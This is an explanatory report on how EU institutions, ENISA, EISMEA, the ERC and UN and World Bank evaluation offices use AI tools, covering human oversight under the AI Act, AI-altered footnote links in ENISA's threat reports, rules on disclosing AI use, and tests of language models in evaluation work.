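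Applying this to AI requires an analogy, since both cases concerned organisations that had received powers to act, whereas CHAI has no legal powers. The Commission could reasonably say that an official who reads an AI summary delegates no more than an official who asks an intern to summarise a file. O'Reilly answered that AI systems are not entirely predictable or explainable, so institutions should consider whether the tasks they hand over are technical, clearly defined and open to strict review.

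Her test works well for separating some tasks. Finding every contribution that mentions a particular pesticide is a clearly defined task, and two people checking the results would mostly agree. Identifying the five most important concerns, however, requires deciding how much weight to give a toxicologist's warning against 5,000 identical letters. If officials adopt the tool's five concerns without looking at those it ranked lower, its choice has replaced theirs, which is close to what troubled the Court in *Meroni*. No court appears to have extended the rule to software in this way, but the concern behind it is a good reason to have people rank public concerns.

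Another judgment on O'Reilly's list may be more useful in everyday work. In 2005 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the Commission's decision to block a merger between Tetra Laval, the packaging company, and Sidel, which made machines for plastic bottles. The Court said that judges must examine whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation. A case handler who checks only the documents that the software selected cannot show that the evidence is complete.

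These principles are easiest to enforce when a decision directly affects somebody. A company facing a fine can challenge the evidence in court. A person whose comment on a draft law was misclassified has a much weaker claim, because Article 41 protects the handling of a person's own affairs. The Commission therefore faces the least legal pressure to check the consultation tool's output, although the tool could influence laws that apply to everyone.

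### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies to EU institutions, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees their compliance. Article 2(4) of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains a limited exemption for international organisations, but the EU's own institutions cannot use it. Most of the Act's detailed duties, including those on human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems.

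Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that deploy these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Commission would have both sets of duties for a high-risk tool that it built and used itself. Neither article specifically requires anyone to sample what a system has filtered out, though reviewers would probably struggle to understand a search tool's limits without doing so.

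Whether the Commission's three tools come under these duties depends mainly on Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Its entry on democratic processes concerns systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote, so a tool that summarises comments on draft laws would fall outside it. The law-enforcement entry concerns criminal offences, and the EU treats its competition fines as non-criminal, so that entry would not cover competition cases. CHAI comes closest to a listed use, that of helping judicial authorities research facts and law and apply the law to a case. It does rather similar work, but the Commission is not a court. On a plain reading, none of the three tools is high-risk, although Commission officials told the European Ombudsman in September 2024 that they had not yet assessed whether the tools were.

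A system used for a purpose that the AI Act lists as high-risk can still be exempt from that classification under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks and tasks that only prepare for a human assessment. The Act's recitals give searching, indexing and translating documents as examples of preparatory work. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile individuals.

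AI that performs only a "preparatory" task can still have considerable influence on a decision. A benefits office that uses AI to translate an application has a strong claim to the exemption, assuming the translation is good. If its software sorts applications into "probably eligible" and "probably not", officials still make the decision, but they are likely to read the two groups differently. The organisation that develops the system first judges for itself whether the exemption applies, and it has an obvious interest in finding that it does. At the September meeting, the Commission's representatives said that a system owner could drop certain functions to keep a tool out of the high-risk category. That could make the tool safer, but it could also relieve the owner of oversight duties while staff still depended on the remaining functions.

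Most tools that inform policy will therefore fall outside the Act's strict oversight duties, either because their use is not on the list or because they count as preparatory. O'Reilly suggested that the Commission adopt a voluntary code applying some of the high-risk requirements to other systems, and the Commission said it would consider later whether one was needed. A more general duty to support staff's understanding of AI does apply. The revised text does not require any particular level of knowledge, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains, so a brief online course might be enough.

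*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use before the new date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that public authorities do not get this open-ended exemption. The original Act gave them until 2 August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, which is why O'Reilly wrote in 2024 that the requirements would in principle apply only from 2030.

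If that deadline stands, an institution that launched a high-risk system in November 2027 would have almost three years to comply, while one that launched in January 2028 would have to comply immediately. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists a separate deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components of certain large EU databases that are in service before 2 August 2027. None of the three tools in the inquiry is one of these components.

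### What has happened since the inquiry

When the inquiry ended, all three tools were still in development or procurement, and the Commission planned to decide on their use after testing. It is unclear whether any has since entered regular service, or whether the verification guidelines have been issued. In AI@EC, the Commission had promised operational guidelines and a register of AI systems by mid-2024, but it was still working on the guidelines that July, and in December O'Reilly suggested that it consider making a register available.

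The Commission has developed GPT@EC, a general-purpose AI system that other EU institutions can also use. Its range of uses makes it harder to leave verification to system owners. The owner of a consultation tool can specify how to check a consultation summary, but the owner of GPT@EC cannot easily do so for every task, because one official may use it to correct the grammar in a letter and another to summarise 300 submissions. The second official needs to know how to look for omissions, whatever the system's general instructions are. The Commission's 2023 staff guidelines on generative AI dealt with publicly available online tools.

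The most detailed current guidance for EU institutions is the EDPS's September 2025 analysis of human oversight and its May 2026 checklist. Both focus on decisions about individuals, but the EDPS takes a firmer view of supporting tools than the Commission did. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants the institution to presume the system operates autonomously and to organise oversight accordingly. It gives the example of police in Durham, England, who began using software in 2017 to assess whether suspects would reoffend. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the software's recommendations.

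On this view, how staff use a tool matters much more than whether it is called a back-office system. The EDPS checklist includes several ways to find out how they use it. An institution can record how often reviewers override the system and how many errors they detect, periodically ask them to decide without its help, and plant known errors to see whether they notice. It can also limit their workload.

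The planted errors are important because a low override rate is ambiguous. If case handlers accept 98% of CHAI's drafts, either the drafts are excellent or the handlers have stopped reading them. A manager could find out which by planting a draft that relies on a repealed directive and making sure it never reaches a complainant.

### The Ombudsman's own rule

The European Ombudsman's office now uses AI too, including a trial of GPT@EC. Under the rules it described as of December 2025, staff may not use AI to take decisions, make recommendations, assess admissibility, determine outcomes or prioritise complaints. These limits are simpler to apply because staff don't first have to classify a system's risk or decide whether its influence is "material".

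The ban on prioritising complaints is especially sensible because sorting a queue determines whose problem gets attention first, even though it looks like preparatory work. The Commission's competition software would do much the same with company documents. The Commission could hardly copy the rule as it stands, because a department with millions of documents and a merger deadline cannot be as strict as a complaints office. It could, however, draw up a similar list of prohibited uses and put the choice of which public concerns matter most at the top.

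Ombudsman staff may still use AI to research laws, improve drafts of decisions, and summarise large documents attached to complaints. They must check the output carefully before using it, though the office does not set out how. The Ombudsman can normally take up a complaint only if the complainant has first raised the matter with the institution concerned. Suppose a complainant sends 300 pages about a dispute with an EU agency, and the email proving he contacted the agency first is on page 212. If the AI summary leaves out the email, a staff member who relies on the summary may reject the complaint as inadmissible, even though the office would have followed its rule that a person assesses admissibility. The staff member could prevent this mistake by searching the attachments for the email, or asking the complainant for it, before rejecting the complaint.

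## False references in the EU cybersecurity agency's reports

In late 2025, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) published two reports in which some footnotes had links that did not work, so readers could not use them to trace claims to their sources. The agency later explained that AI editing had altered some valid links. ENISA intends its threat reports to contribute to policy making, so some readers will act on them.

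The October report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), analysed 4,875 cyber incidents from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly using public sources. The November report was probably the one on threats to public administration, which ENISA (2025) published on 6 November and revised on 9 January 2026 "to correct some broken links and typos".

### How researchers noticed

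Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, found the errors. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which draws on reporting by the magazine *Der Spiegel*, they found many passages inconclusive, so they tried the links. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes were incorrect. This was evidently the October report, because its corrected version also has 492 footnotes.

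One of these links contained an error that is hard to explain by an innocent cause, such as a publisher reorganising its website. It pointed to a supposed Microsoft page about a Russian hacker group, and the web address included the name APT29. Many security companies use that name, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft is very particular about these names and has published a guide to them, according to hatr, a reporter who covered the case.

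People usually copy a web address from their browser, so they have no reason to replace a name in it with a synonym. A language model generates an address piece by piece, based on what text is likely to come next. Changing "Midnight Blizzard" to "APT29" is harmless in an ordinary sentence, because both names refer to the same group, but in a web address it leads to a page that doesn't exist. The Microsoft link is therefore good evidence that AI wrote or altered the footnote, but it doesn't show whether the footnote was based on a real page.

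### ENISA's explanation and corrections

ENISA told *Der Spiegel* that it took responsibility for "deficiencies". It blamed "human errors" and said it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". *EU-Cybersicherheitsbehörde produzierte in Berichten Fehler durch KI*, a German wire report by dts Nachrichtenagentur, adds that ENISA said this editing had changed some valid links and that the report's statements were still sound.

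heise online, however, reported that officials had admitted to "hallucinated" sources, which would mean that AI had made them up. The difference matters. If an editing tool garbled the address of a real article, someone at ENISA had presumably read that article, and the claim may well be right. If the tool invented the article, there may be no evidence for the claim at all.

The corrected October report doesn't show which footnotes changed or why. Its change log has two entries, from December 2025 and January 2026, and both read only "References edited". A reader who saved the original file can compare the two versions, but anyone else who relied on footnote 212, for example, can't tell whether it used to cite a different source. The report still has 492 footnotes, so ENISA probably repaired or replaced the bad ones instead of deleting them along with the claims they supported.

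The corrected version still misspells "Acknowledgements" in a heading, and its back cover has a row of Xs and zeros where the catalogue number should be. These slips are harmless, but they suggest that nobody reread the whole document closely before ENISA reissued it.

### Dead links, invented sources and unsupported claims

Suppose a report claims that a criminal gang attacked 40 European ports, and cites an article by a security company. The reference can fail in three ways:

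- **Dead link:** the company published the article, but the address in the footnote doesn't lead to it.
- **Invented source:** the company never published such an article.
- **Unsupported claim:** the article exists and the link works, but it describes 40 attempted attacks worldwide.

The researchers found dead links in ENISA's reports. hatr reports that 5% of all links in the October report were dead, and dts Nachrichtenagentur gives a figure of just under 5% of the report's footnotes, which roughly matches the 26 out of 492.

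It is less clear whether any of the sources were invented. Checking would mean searching for each missing article by title, looking for its address in a web archive and perhaps asking the supposed publisher. The press accounts don't give the results of such a search for all 26 footnotes. The Microsoft link may point to a page that was invented, or it may be a valid link that a tool changed, which is ENISA's account.

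Nobody has publicly shown that a real source failed to support a claim. The other 466 footnotes may still contain such errors, because a working link is no evidence that the source says what the report claims. For example, Boutemeur and colleagues write that ClearFake, a campaign that used hacked websites to spread malware, resulted in "9 300 confirmed infections". The web address in the footnote contains the words "infects 9300 sites". The sentence is accurate if it refers to infected websites, but readers could easily think that 9,300 people had malware on their computers. There is no sign that AI caused this ambiguity, which is common in human writing, but a reviewer would have to open the article to notice it.

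### Did the errors affect the findings?

No published evidence shows that any of the report's main findings were wrong. The highlights in *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, ENISA's press release for the October report, are mostly counts from the 4,875 incidents. For instance, about 77% of the incidents were attacks that flood a website with traffic to make it unavailable. That figure comes from ENISA's own dataset, so 26 wrong footnotes elsewhere would not change it.

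Other claims depend on outside sources. Both the report and the press release state that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of social engineering worldwide by early 2025. (Social engineering means tricking people into giving access or information, most commonly through fraudulent messages, known as phishing.) Because the figure is worldwide, it must come from outside ENISA's dataset, which covers threats to the EU. A ministry might quote it when asking for money to train its staff. If the link in the footnote were dead, the ministry couldn't easily find out who had measured the 80% or how.

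It isn't public whether that footnote was among the 26. ENISA says its statements are valid, which is plausible, particularly if the links worked before the editing. But readers have to trust ENISA on this, when the footnotes were supposed to let them check for themselves.

### The checks ENISA already had

ENISA (2025) published its methodology for these reports in August 2025, two months before the first one appeared. The methodology includes several quality checks, but most concern the evidence and the analysis, and a dead link could pass all of them.

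Analysts grade each source from A to F for reliability and each piece of information from 1 to 6 for credibility. They do this while collecting material, before anyone writes the footnotes, so ENISA could have published its 26 bad references even if analysts had graded every source perfectly.

Other experts then validate the draft by reviewing and commenting on it. Boutemeur and colleagues thank national liaison officers, incident response teams and ENISA's partnership programme for this validation, and industry groups for their comments. A railway security specialist can judge whether the pages on transport are plausible but has little reason to click on footnotes about banking.

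The methodology also requires an internal review, an expert group, management approval and proofreading. It does not require anyone to test the links or compare claims with their sources. The proofreader had the best chance of finding a dead link, but only by clicking on it, because a wrong address looks like a correct one.

It also puts "final edits" after the proofreading, immediately before publication. ENISA's reported explanation doesn't include when staff used AI. If they used it for those final edits, a proofreader could have clicked on all 492 links earlier and found nothing wrong.

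A script could catch this failure at any stage by comparing the web addresses in a document before and after an AI edit. An edit for style shouldn't change any of them, so staff need to look at every difference. They would see the altered Microsoft address without opening any pages. The script only detects changes, so it wouldn't help if the address had been wrong from the start.

### How many footnotes to check

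Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, told *Der Spiegel*, "All it would have taken was one click." One click can expose a dead link, but a proofreader who tests one footnote at random has only a 5% chance of picking one of the 26 bad ones.

The chance rises quickly with more checks. The first footnote drawn is good with a probability of 466/492. If it is good, 465 good ones remain among 491, so the second is good with a probability of 465/491, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance of finding no errors, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of finding at least one:

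P(at least one) = 1 − (466/492 × 465/491 × …), with one fraction for each footnote checked.

With ten checks, the result is about 42%, so a proofreader who tested ten links would more likely than not have found nothing wrong. With 50 checks, it is about 94%. The same calculation for reports with fewer errors gives much lower chances:

| Bad footnotes among 492 | 10 checked | 50 checked | 100 checked |
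|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 42% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 42% | 68% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 20% |

Checking a sample of 50 footnotes is therefore a good way to discover that a report has a serious problem, but a poor way to find every error. If the sample contains even one altered link, it is sensible to check all the other links. The proofreader also has to choose the footnotes at random, because testing the first 50 could miss all the errors if an editing tool damaged only one chapter.

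There is little reason to check only a sample of references for dead links. Clicking on 492 links takes about two hours at 15 seconds each, and software can do most of the work in minutes. The program requests each page and records the code the website returns, such as 404 for a missing page. Someone then has to look at the failures, because some websites block automated visitors. The program can also miss a dead link if the website redirects visitors to its home page when an article is missing.

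A program that only checks whether a cited page loads will find an invented source if its address is also invented, as often happens. It will miss a made-up article title attached to a working link, and it can't detect unsupported claims because it doesn't compare the page with the sentence that cites it.

That comparison takes far longer. At ten minutes per source, checking all 492 references would take 82 hours, or about two working weeks, while checking 50 would take just over a working day. Reviewers can also miss mismatches. If 26 references don't support their claims and a reviewer has a 70% chance of recognising each mismatch she checks, she has about an 86% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 50, compared with 94% if she never missed any.

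That day is probably best spent reading the sources for the most important claims first, then a random sample of the rest. The source for the 80% figure for AI-supported phishing would be among the first, well ahead of a footnote for the date of a minor attack.

### How often AI gets sources wrong

Government documents have also contained false references. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, South Africa withdrew a draft AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated, and a US government report on children's health cited studies that did not exist.

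These cases can't be used to estimate how often current AI models invent or misattribute sources. In ENISA's report 5% of references were bad, and in South Africa's at least 9% were, but these percentages cover only the references that remained after staff had finished with each document. It isn't known how many references AI had handled, or how many errors staff had already removed. The documents also drew attention because they contained errors, so they are not a fair sample of official reports.

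A model that can search the web should invent fewer sources than one that relies on memory, because it can link to pages it has just retrieved. It can still misrepresent what is on those pages. Better search may leave an organisation with fewer dead links but just as many unsupported claims, which are harder to spot than dead links. After clicking on 40 working links, a reviewer may also be less inclined to read the pages.

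An organisation can estimate its AI tool's error rate by having someone check 100 claims with references that the tool has produced on the organisation's usual subjects. The reviewer would open every source and count dead links, invented sources and unsupported claims separately. Even if the reviewer found no errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 15 bad footnotes in a report with 492.

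### ENISA's new AI policy

ENISA (2026) adopted an AI policy in April 2026 that fills some of the gaps in the methodology. The policy requires a human to verify and proofread all public reports, including references and footnotes, before publication. Staff may not use AI to draft significant portions of a public report. They must always acknowledge the use of AI, which, according to the researchers, ENISA had not done in the two reports.

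Staff must also keep a record of their prompts where applicable. Such a record would have helped ENISA work out which passages had gone through an editing tool, and so which footnotes to check first.

The policy doesn't define human verification, though. Staff could comply by clicking on each link, or by reading each source and comparing it with the text. Clicking on the links takes two hours for a report of this length and reading the sources takes two weeks, so under a deadline most people will only click on the links unless a manager asks for more. They can't always have AI read the sources either, because the policy forbids entering copyrighted works such as scientific articles into AI tools without permission.

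Staff may still use AI to edit text and to proofread the final drafts of public reports. These tasks are much like the "minor editorial revisions" that ENISA blamed for the altered links. The policy requires a person to verify the report before publication, but it doesn't require this check to come after the last AI edit. If an AI tool proofreads the report after a person has checked the footnotes, the links need checking again.

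## Disclosure of AI use by outside experts and staff in EU bodies

An official who receives an expert's assessment usually assumes that the expert has read the material. If the expert used a chatbot instead of reading it, the assessment may look the same. ENISA similarly had not disclosed to readers of its threat reports that its staff used AI to edit them.

The official also needs to know what the AI did, because different uses require different checks. Suppose a start-up applies for EU money to develop a leak detector for water pipes, and an outside expert writes in her review that a cheaper product is already on the market. If she got this from a chatbot, the official handling the application should find out whether the product exists. If she used AI to translate her notes, he should compare the review with the notes, which may refer to a product still in development. If AI summarised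 the application for her, he should check whether the summary left out a price comparison. An official who doesn't know about the AI has no reason to choose any of these checks, and he won't have time to do all of them for every review.

### The Polish company's complaint

The European Innovation Council, an EU funding body, supports start-ups and small companies that develop new products. The European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA) handles the applications and has outside experts assess them. A company based in Poland applied to the Council's Accelerator programme in the round that closed on 8 November 2023, but did not get funding.

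The company alleged that experts had delegated their evaluation to AI systems run by outside firms, and that this might have made the process unfair. It also argued that experts might have revealed confidential business information by uploading details of its proposal, and it asked for compensation. The European Ombudsman's letter opening an inquiry into the complaint, *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA)*, doesn't mention any evidence from the company, such as a suspicious phrase in a review.

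When EISMEA asked the experts, some acknowledged using AI, but only for "ancillary tasks", according to the case summary in the European Ombudsman's *Search inquiries*. The agency established that they had used it to edit their reviews and research background information. After investigating further, the agency explained why this had not harmed the company's application in a reply to the company.

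Teresa Anjinho, who had succeeded Emily O'Reilly as Ombudsman, opened the inquiry on 4 February 2026. O'Reilly's 2024 inquiry had dealt with the Commission's own tools, while Anjinho's concerned tools that experts chose for themselves. She limited it to the rules on experts' use of AI and how open EISMEA was about that use. She considered the agency's explanation of the evaluation clear and reasonable, and did not investigate the alleged leak or the claim for compensation. The only established facts are that some experts used AI for editing and research. There is no finding that AI evaluated the proposal or that confidential information leaked, but the Ombudsman did not rule out a leak.

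"Ancillary" tasks can still affect the result. An AI edit could change "the applicant gives no evidence of demand" to "there is no demand", which is a much harsher criticism. Background research may matter even more. If a chatbot makes up a rival to the leak detector, the expert may give the application a low score for originality, even though she has read all of it and written the review herself.

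The experts also had an obvious reason to describe their use of AI as minor. Without records from the time, EISMEA would have found it hard to tell whether an expert had asked a chatbot to improve their grammar or to give an opinion.

### Rules for experts, then and now

It is unclear which AI rules applied to the experts in late 2023. The European Commission's *Guidelines for staff on the use of online available generative artificial intelligence*, from April 2023, cover officials, contractors and other service providers. They forbid sharing non-public information with such tools, so pasting a draft review into a public chatbot would probably have broken them if they also covered expert evaluators. Separate European guidelines advise researchers not to use generative AI in peer reviews or evaluations, as ResearchConnect's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Responsible Use of AI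 in Research* explains, but these did not appear until March 2024.

Anjinho put seven questions to EISMEA and the Commission. She asked how they had assessed the risks, what rules applied and what other guidance experts received. Another question was whether they were considering mentioning AI explicitly in experts' contracts, which suggests that the contracts did not yet do so. She also asked whether experts had to disclose their use of AI, whether EISMEA ever looked into such use without a complaint, and how it had handled any similar complaints.

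The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (2026) announced the outcome on 30 October. The Commission had recently specified that experts may use third-party AI only for ancillary tasks and must document that use. Anjinho considered this an improvement, but objected that EU bodies would ask for the documentation only after a complaint about an expert's use of AI. She suggested that the Commission explore how experts could provide it without being asked. It is unclear whether the Commission will do so.

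If the records stay with the experts until someone complains, officials will never see most of them. Applicants can't see them either, so their only grounds for suspecting that an expert used AI are in the review itself. Successful applicants have no reason to complain. If an expert relies on a chatbot's false claim that a product has no competitors, the applicant may get the money, and the companies that lost out are unlikely to discover why.

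### The ChatGPT link in a Commission reply

The Commission's own staff have faced a similar complaint. In November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was using generative AI in public documents. Its evidence was a link marked "utm_source=chatgpt.com" in a Commission reply to a request for documents. In RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, Kris Shrishak of the ICCL argues that public bodies should disclose any use of generative AI in public documents and name the tool, even if staff have assessed its output.

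A "utm_source" label at the end of a web address lets the website's owner see where visitors came from. A newsletter might add one with its own name, and ChatGPT adds one to links it provides. ChatGPT's label is good evidence that somebody got the link from ChatGPT, because the page normally opens without it and an official would have hardly any reason to type it by hand.

The label proves little else. The official may have used ChatGPT as a search engine, read the page and written the reply herself, or she may have pasted in a paragraph of AI text. She may also have copied the link from a colleague's email without noticing the label. The label does not show that the page was wrong or that anyone entered confidential information into ChatGPT. RTÉ reports the ICCL's claim that ChatGPT had "generated" the link, which could suggest an invented address, but ChatGPT can also add the label to the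 link for a genuine page it has found.

A missing label doesn't rule out AI use either. An official who reads the linked page and then deletes the label has done a better job than one who pastes the link unread, but only the second official's link still shows that AI was used. Outsiders therefore can't use these labels to estimate how often or how carefully staff use AI.

A spokesperson replied that the Commission had its own GPT tool and used AI in its daily work, "but there is always human oversight". But the label points to the public ChatGPT service, not to GPT@EC, the Commission's internal tool. A general assurance about oversight doesn't establish who checked this reply or whether that person opened the linked page. It is unclear whether the Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into the ICCL's complaint.

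### What the staff guidelines require

The Commission's 2023 guidelines for publicly available AI tools contain five rules:

1. Staff must never give these tools personal data, or anything "not already in the public domain".
2. They should "always critically assess" responses for "potential biases and factually inaccurate information".
3. They should always critically assess whether the output violates intellectual property rights, particularly copyright.
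4. They "shall never directly replicate the output of a generative AI model in public documents".
5. They should never rely on these tools for "critical and time-sensitive processes".

None of these rules requires staff to tell a manager or reader that they used AI. Whoever drafts a text has to assess the AI's answer critically, but the official who signs it may not know that the drafter used AI.

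The fourth rule could even make AI use harder to notice. If ChatGPT gives the wrong date for a new directive, an official can repeat the mistake in her own words and still comply with the ban on direct copying. The second rule should catch the mistake, but it doesn't specify what she should compare the answer with.

The link in the ICCL's complaint may have broken the fourth rule, since on a literal reading a copied link is AI output. But the rule seems to be aimed at Commission texts, "notably legally binding ones", and a web address is only useful if staff copy it exactly.

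The Commission has since revised the guidelines. Its spokesperson said the latest update was in May 2025, while Le Borgne, in *I would like access to Guidelines for staff*, requested a version revised in July 2025. The two dates may refer to different updates. The Commission responded to the request by releasing several AI guides, including one for staff on online tools and one for managers.

The 2023 rules do not cover the Commission's internal tools, which the Commission assesses case by case. An official who switches from ChatGPT to GPT@EC therefore needs separate instructions on checking the answers, even though both tools' answers can be wrong in the same ways.

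### Ban, disclosure or approved tools

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds scientific research for the EU, partly bans the use of AI in reviewing grant proposals. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (ERC, 2026) forbids reviewers to use AI to assess a proposal's merit, draft a review, or summarise a proposal so that they can avoid reading it in full. This applies even if the AI runs on the reviewer's own computer or the reviewer revises the draft. Reviewers may use AI to polish their language or search for information on the topic, but must verify what they find.

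The official who receives the review can verify very little of this, because an AI summary produced on a reviewer's laptop leaves no obvious trace in the finished text. A ban is more useful once evidence emerges, because an official who learns that AI drafted a review doesn't have to work out whether the draft influenced the score. But the permitted searches can still return a competitor that doesn't exist, and the ERC's guidelines don't require reviewers to report those searches.

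One drawback of the ban is that reviewers are not allowed to ask AI whether their review is missing important points, because the ERC treats judging importance as part of the reviewer's job. A reviewer who had already written her assessment could use such a check to find a page she had overlooked, and then judge its importance herself. Still, the ERC's rule is easier to follow than one that depends on when a reviewer consulted the AI.

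Mandatory disclosure gives the official more information. Staff of the European Parliament have had to disclose their use of AI since 2024, according to TechCentral.ie's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*. UA.News' *European Parliament prepares AI use guidelines for MEPs* calls the 2024 text "recommendations", so it is unclear how binding the duty is. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) don't yet have to disclose AI use in speeches or amendments. The Parliament is preparing guidelines for them that would combine disclosure with a duty to verify the output.

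An MEP received incorrect legal advice from an AI tool, and lawyers spent two days demonstrating the error. If a member discloses that advice came from AI, the lawyers can start by asking for the laws and rulings it relies on and checking that they exist. This might take minutes, and it could catch a known problem, since parliamentary officials have already seen amendments that refer to non-existent laws. It wouldn't save much time if the laws were real but the AI had misinterpreted them.

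Update EU's Czech news report *AI píše pozměňovací návrhy i otázky pro Evropskou komisi* cites unnamed parliamentary sources who claim that the Commission uses AI to answer MEPs' written questions. The claim is unconfirmed, but if it is true, MEPs would need the Commission to disclose this use to know that an answer came from AI.

Allowing only approved internal tools mainly protects confidential information. The Parliament is developing one, the EPGenAI Hub, that runs on its own infrastructure. With such a tool, an official can verify where the information went and, if the tool keeps logs the official can access, see what the user asked. The official still has to check the answer, because a secure tool can omit a page of a proposal just as a public one can.

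Approved tools are harder to arrange for outside experts, who may work on their own computers without access to an EU institution's systems. The European Research Council lets reviewers upload a proposal to a university's internal AI system only if contracts prevent the provider from storing the data or training on it, and keep out unauthorised users. An official would have to see those contracts to verify this, and they would not show what any particular reviewer had used the system for.

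EISMEA could combine these remedies by banning AI assessments, giving experts a secure tool for editing, and asking for a short declaration with every review.

### What disclosure can achieve

One objection is that disclosure alone does not correct errors. If a review cites a competitor that ChatGPT invented, the error remains after the expert declares that she used ChatGPT. If most experts use AI to correct their grammar, most reviews will carry the same declaration and officials will soon stop reading it. Dishonest experts can also leave it out.

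A declaration of AI use is useful only if it helps someone decide what to check. Suppose EISMEA receives 900 reviews in one funding round, and experts declare that they used AI in 200 of them. If the form has only a yes-or-no box, an official has to examine all 200 without knowing what to look for. If the form also asks what the AI was used for, she may find that experts used it to correct grammar in 160 reviews and to search for competing products in 40. At 15 minutes per review, she can check the products in those 40 in ten hours, before the agency awards any money.

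She should also check the factual claims in a random sample of the other reviews. This can catch false claims whether a person or an AI wrote them, though it won't reveal which experts hid their use of AI. The agency also has to treat permitted uses as routine, because experts who expect to lose work for disclosing that they corrected their grammar with AI will stop disclosing it.

The declaration can be short. For the leak detector, the expert might write: "I used ChatGPT to search for competing products, and it named three. I found two on the manufacturers' websites but could not find the third." The official would then know to ask whether the expert's criticism depends on the third product.

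## AI in evaluations by the United Nations and the World Bank

An official who knows that an expert used AI can decide what to check, but she won't know how often the tool makes mistakes. Evaluation offices are well placed to measure this. They judge whether an organisation's projects worked, which requires reading and labelling many documents. People have done this by hand for years, so an office can give an AI model the same documents and compare its answers with theirs.

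### From project files to the board

The World Bank finances government projects such as roads, schools and wells. *Advanced content analysis*, by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), describes the group as independent of the Bank's management and reporting directly to the Executive Board, whose directors represent the member governments. When a project ends, the staff who ran it write a report on how well it went. IEG validates every one of these reports, which means its evaluators examine the evidence and reach their own verdict.

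According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *IEG Annual Report 2025* (2025), IEG sent seven thematic, sectoral or corporate evaluations and five country evaluations to the Board's Committee on Development Effectiveness in the 2025 financial year. The full Board received an annual report on the Bank's results. IEG checks management's record of what it has done about earlier recommendations.

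Directors read evaluations partly because they don't want to rely on managers to judge their own work. They are therefore more likely to believe a mistake in an evaluation than the same mistake in a manager's report, and few readers will check the project files.

If an evaluation office wants to know whether village water pumps keep working after a project's money runs out, AI could help with four parts of the job.

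The first is finding the projects, which is harder than it sounds because a school-building project may also have drilled wells without mentioning them in its title. *Identifying a Portfolio Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Germany's development evaluation institute, DEval, explains that evaluators need a comprehensive list of projects to draw conclusions about the range of work and the money spent, but often lack a clear definition of the subject or any labels to search for. The institute tried using AI to find the relevant projects in an evaluation of circular-economy projects.

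Next, someone has to label the passages about repairs and extract the results. If a report lists 180 of 240 pumps as still working, the model might record 240. Finally, evaluators draft a synthesis, such as "Pumps lasted longer where villages collected a fee for repairs." Directors will remember that sentence, which depends on all the earlier steps. It could be wrong even though every quotation behind it is accurate, for example if the search missed the wells at schools, where no one collected fees and the pumps worked well.

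### The UN evaluators' principles

UN agencies have their own evaluation offices, which cooperate through the United Nations Evaluation Group (UNEG). UNEG's Data Analytics and AI Working Group has more than 53 members from 21 agencies. The working group prepared a document with five ethical principles for using AI in evaluations, which supplement the ten principles for the whole UN system. UNEG approved the document as a reference document at its 2025 annual meeting (UNEG, 2025).

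Evaluation offices can consult the UNEG reference document, but like the UN-wide texts, it binds evaluators only if their agency writes it into its own policy or into consultants' contracts. The document also discusses why UN evaluators need a more comprehensive guidance protocol, so UNEG evidently saw the principles as a start.

A protocol would be useful because ethical principles can establish that a person should be responsible for an AI finding, but not how many of 4,000 labelled passages that person should read. They also cannot set an acceptable number of errors, because that depends on the question. However, the evaluation office of the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances rural projects, worked with IEG on a guidance note that gives more specific advice about testing language models.

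### Nine experiments at the World Bank

The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) started with nine experiments in June 2023. Its staff gave AI models tasks that colleagues had already done in the usual way, and compared the results. They mostly tested GPT-4 and the Bank's internal tool, mAI, which then ran on the older GPT-3.5. They used only public information and allowed some follow-up questions, but monitored the time spent because lengthy prompting would cancel out any time the tool saved.

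| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Write code to prepare text for analysis | Correct after several rounds of fixes |
| Explain existing code | Very good |
| Label projects as related to disaster risk or not | GPT-4 over 76% accurate, mAI about 57% |
| Label sentences as positive or negative | GPT-4 94.5%, IEG's best earlier model 86.8% |
| Write code to repeat a statistical study | Reproduced the study's results |
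| Summarise an evaluation of the Bank's work in Morocco | Accurate and well written |
| Generate images in the style of an Albanian town | Hard to tell how closely they resembled real ones |
| Write a short literature review | Plausible, with many invented references |
| Synthesise six project evaluations | Suitable overall messages, with invented examples |

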